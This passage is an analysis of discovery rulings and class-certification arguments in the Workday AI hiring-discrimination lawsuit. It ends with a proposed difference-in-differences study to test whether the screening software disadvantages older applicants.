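In federal lawsuits, a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Judge Beeler took control to mean a legal right to obtain the data on demand, and found that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had one. Workday's standard contract gives the customer ownership of its content, and CDF Labor Law says Workday stores each customer's data separately. According to HaystackID's *AI Governance*, Workday promised to keep the information confidential except as "required by Law", and customers could ask a court to block a disclosure. On this view, Workday stores its customers' data but has no right to read it.

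The obvious objection to Judge Beeler's ruling is that Workday does possess the disputed material. After the plaintiffs challenged the ruling, Judge Lin told Workday to respond on the question of possession, but nine days later she let the ruling stand.

The ruling can be reconciled with Judge Lin's May 2025 finding that Workday could probably reach this data under a court order, because the judges were answering different questions. In 2025 the issue was whether applicants could feasibly be found and notified. Judge Lin answered on an incomplete record and left open how far the contracts' exception for court orders went. In 2026 the issue was whether Workday was entitled to the data whenever it asked, and permission to obey a court order does not amount to such a right.

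The result is circular for the plaintiffs. Workday may release the data if a court orders it to, but the court won't order it to because Workday has no right to the data without an order. Workday may also be found to act as the employers' agent when it scores applicants, even though it doesn't control the record of those scores. These findings would be legally consistent, because who did the work is a separate question from who is entitled to the files. Any vendor that rents out screening software on similar terms can now make the same argument.

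The plaintiffs can instead ask the employers for the data. Workday suggested this in 2025, according to the Bloomberg Law article quoted in Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But when the plaintiffs sent subpoenas, some recipients told them to get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler noticed this and encouraged the parties to work it out together.

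Subpoenas could still work, because the plaintiffs don't need every customer's data. A few thousand applicants in each group can be enough to measure a gap, and a single large employer could supply that many. Showing that a few employers are typical of the rest would be difficult, and Workday would surely argue that they aren't. Each employer can also contest its subpoena separately.

The plaintiffs also wanted applicants' names and other details restored to anonymous data. Judge Beeler called this request moot because the plaintiffs had told third parties they didn't need names. She granted their request for reports on Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its staff. Maatman and colleagues explain that these reports are relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities.

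These documents are a poor substitute for applicant data. Some are EEO-1 reports, the annual forms that count a company's employees by job category, race and sex. They omit age and the people a company turned away. Suppose 20% of a company's new hires are Black. Its software may have treated Black applicants fairly, or 40% of applicants may have been Black and the software rejected most of them. The other documents are from Workday's dealings with the office that monitors federal contractors. They may be more useful if they include figures on applicants. Judge Beeler reminded the parties that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

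### What each side claims now

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify a class action over discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarised by Bot Mutiny, one opposing the class action and the other asking Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says the proposed classes cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. It also says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data.

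That last argument is a good reason not to treat all the features as a single policy. Candidate Skills Match might discriminate while Spotlight does not, and a combined analysis could wrongly attribute one feature's results to the other. But it doesn't follow that every applicant needs a separate trial, because the natural remedy is to test each feature separately and perhaps divide the class the same way.

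Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contains no ages. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs lack evidence of both a disparity and a causal link for their age claim. This account comes from the plaintiffs' opponent and does not cover what the expert found about race and sex. The ages may be missing partly because of the dispute over access. If the data includes graduation years, the expert could have estimated ages from them, as Judge Lin suggested. If it doesn't, the plaintiffs will have to get those years from employers.

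An expert can properly measure a gap without explaining it, but the plaintiffs will eventually need someone to show that the software caused it.

Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She will decide who can sue together, not whether the software discriminates, but her ruling will affect how much evidence comes out. If she breaks up the collective, its 15,000 members would have to sue individually, and very few could afford the statistical work.

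### Why the rejections can't settle it

The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the applicants report the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. If the software were to blame, one might expect applicants to have fared better with the employers without it.

However, people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected. If the declarations describe little besides rejections, the two groups of employers will look alike whatever the software does, so finding no difference between them would not show that the software has no effect.

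Even a complete record of these applications would probably be too small to detect an effect reliably. Suppose the software cuts an older applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 7%. If the plaintiffs made one application to each employer, they would expect about 8 interviews from the 112 employers with the software and 50 from the 500 without it. A standard significance test would miss a difference of that size more than four times out of five. The two groups of employers may also differ in other ways. Those that switch on AI features may be larger and get more applications for each job, which would mean more rejections even if the software were fair.

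The plaintiffs' long runs of rejections are weak evidence too. Workday's system handles about 13 applications for every offer. Someone with a 1 in 13 chance each time would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of 100 straight rejections, but someone applying for very competitive jobs might have a 2% chance each time, which makes the chance of such a run 13%. With so many people applying through Workday, thousands must have had runs like Mobley's for ordinary reasons. Workday also says that he and the other plaintiffs did not meet the minimum qualifications for every job, sometimes left out signs of their age, and received some interviews or offers.

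Neither side can prove much from the plaintiffs' own experiences. Mobley could be right about the software and still be unable to show it with the emails he received.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would follow each application from the score to the decision and compare outcomes before and after employers switched a feature on. For every application, it would need a code for the employer, the job posting, the date, the score, the graduation year and the furthest stage the applicant reached. It would also need the date each employer enabled the feature, but it wouldn't need names.

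The analyst would first check whether older applicants get lower scores than younger ones who apply for the same job. She could estimate age from graduation year by assuming that people graduate at about 22. This puts some late graduates in the wrong group, which would usually make a real gap look smaller. She should separately analyse applicants who leave out their graduation year, a common way to hide one's age. If she adjusts for skills using the list that the software extracted from each résumé, she will miss any bias in how it extracts them.

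Lower scores do no harm if recruiters ignore them, so the next step is to look at who advanced. Define the gap as the younger group's pass rate minus the older group's. Then

effect = (gap after − gap before) where employers switched the feature on − (gap after − gap before) where they did not

This method is called difference-in-differences. Employers that never used the feature show how the gap would probably have changed anyway, for instance because the job market got worse for older people. Here is an invented example:

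| Employers | Younger and older pass rates before | Younger and older pass rates after | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched the feature on | 12% and 10% | 12% and 8% | 2 points |
| Did not | 12% and 10% | 12% and 9.5% | 0.5 points |

The estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points. To detect an effect that small with the usual 80% power, the analyst would need about 27,000 applications in each of the eight groups, or a little over 200,000 in total. In practice she would need more, because decisions by the same employer tend to be similar, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of applications that pass through Workday each year.

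If older applicants get lower scores and the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants widens when employers start using the scores, the software is very likely the cause. If scores differ by age but the gap stays the same, recruiters are probably ignoring them. If the gap widens but scores do not differ by age, something else may have changed at the same time. For example, an employer might have turned the feature on when applications surged and recruiters were already reading them less carefully.

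The analyst can check for this by using the fact that employers switched the feature on at different times. The gap should widen at each employer soon after it switched the feature on, and not before. It should narrow again where an employer later switched the feature off. Applications that the software was "unable to score" also help, because differences in scores can't explain a wider gap among them. If Workday keeps the number behind each label, the analyst can also compare applicants just above and just below the line between "fair" and "good". They should be almost equally suitable, so a jump in interviews at the line would show that recruiters rely on the label. That would also help answer whether employers had delegated part of the decision to Workday.

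The study can't cover employers that had the feature from their first day on Workday, because they have no earlier period to compare. It may also miss employers that switched it on years ago, since they may have deleted the older applications.

Workday can see which customers have enabled the features. The rest of the data belongs to employers but is stored on Workday's servers. If enough employers agreed, a neutral expert could run the analysis there and give both sides only the totals. The plaintiffs would get their answer without seeing anyone's application, and the employers would not have to hand over their files. Workday would risk a bad result, but it would also have its first real chance to prove that its software isn't the problem.
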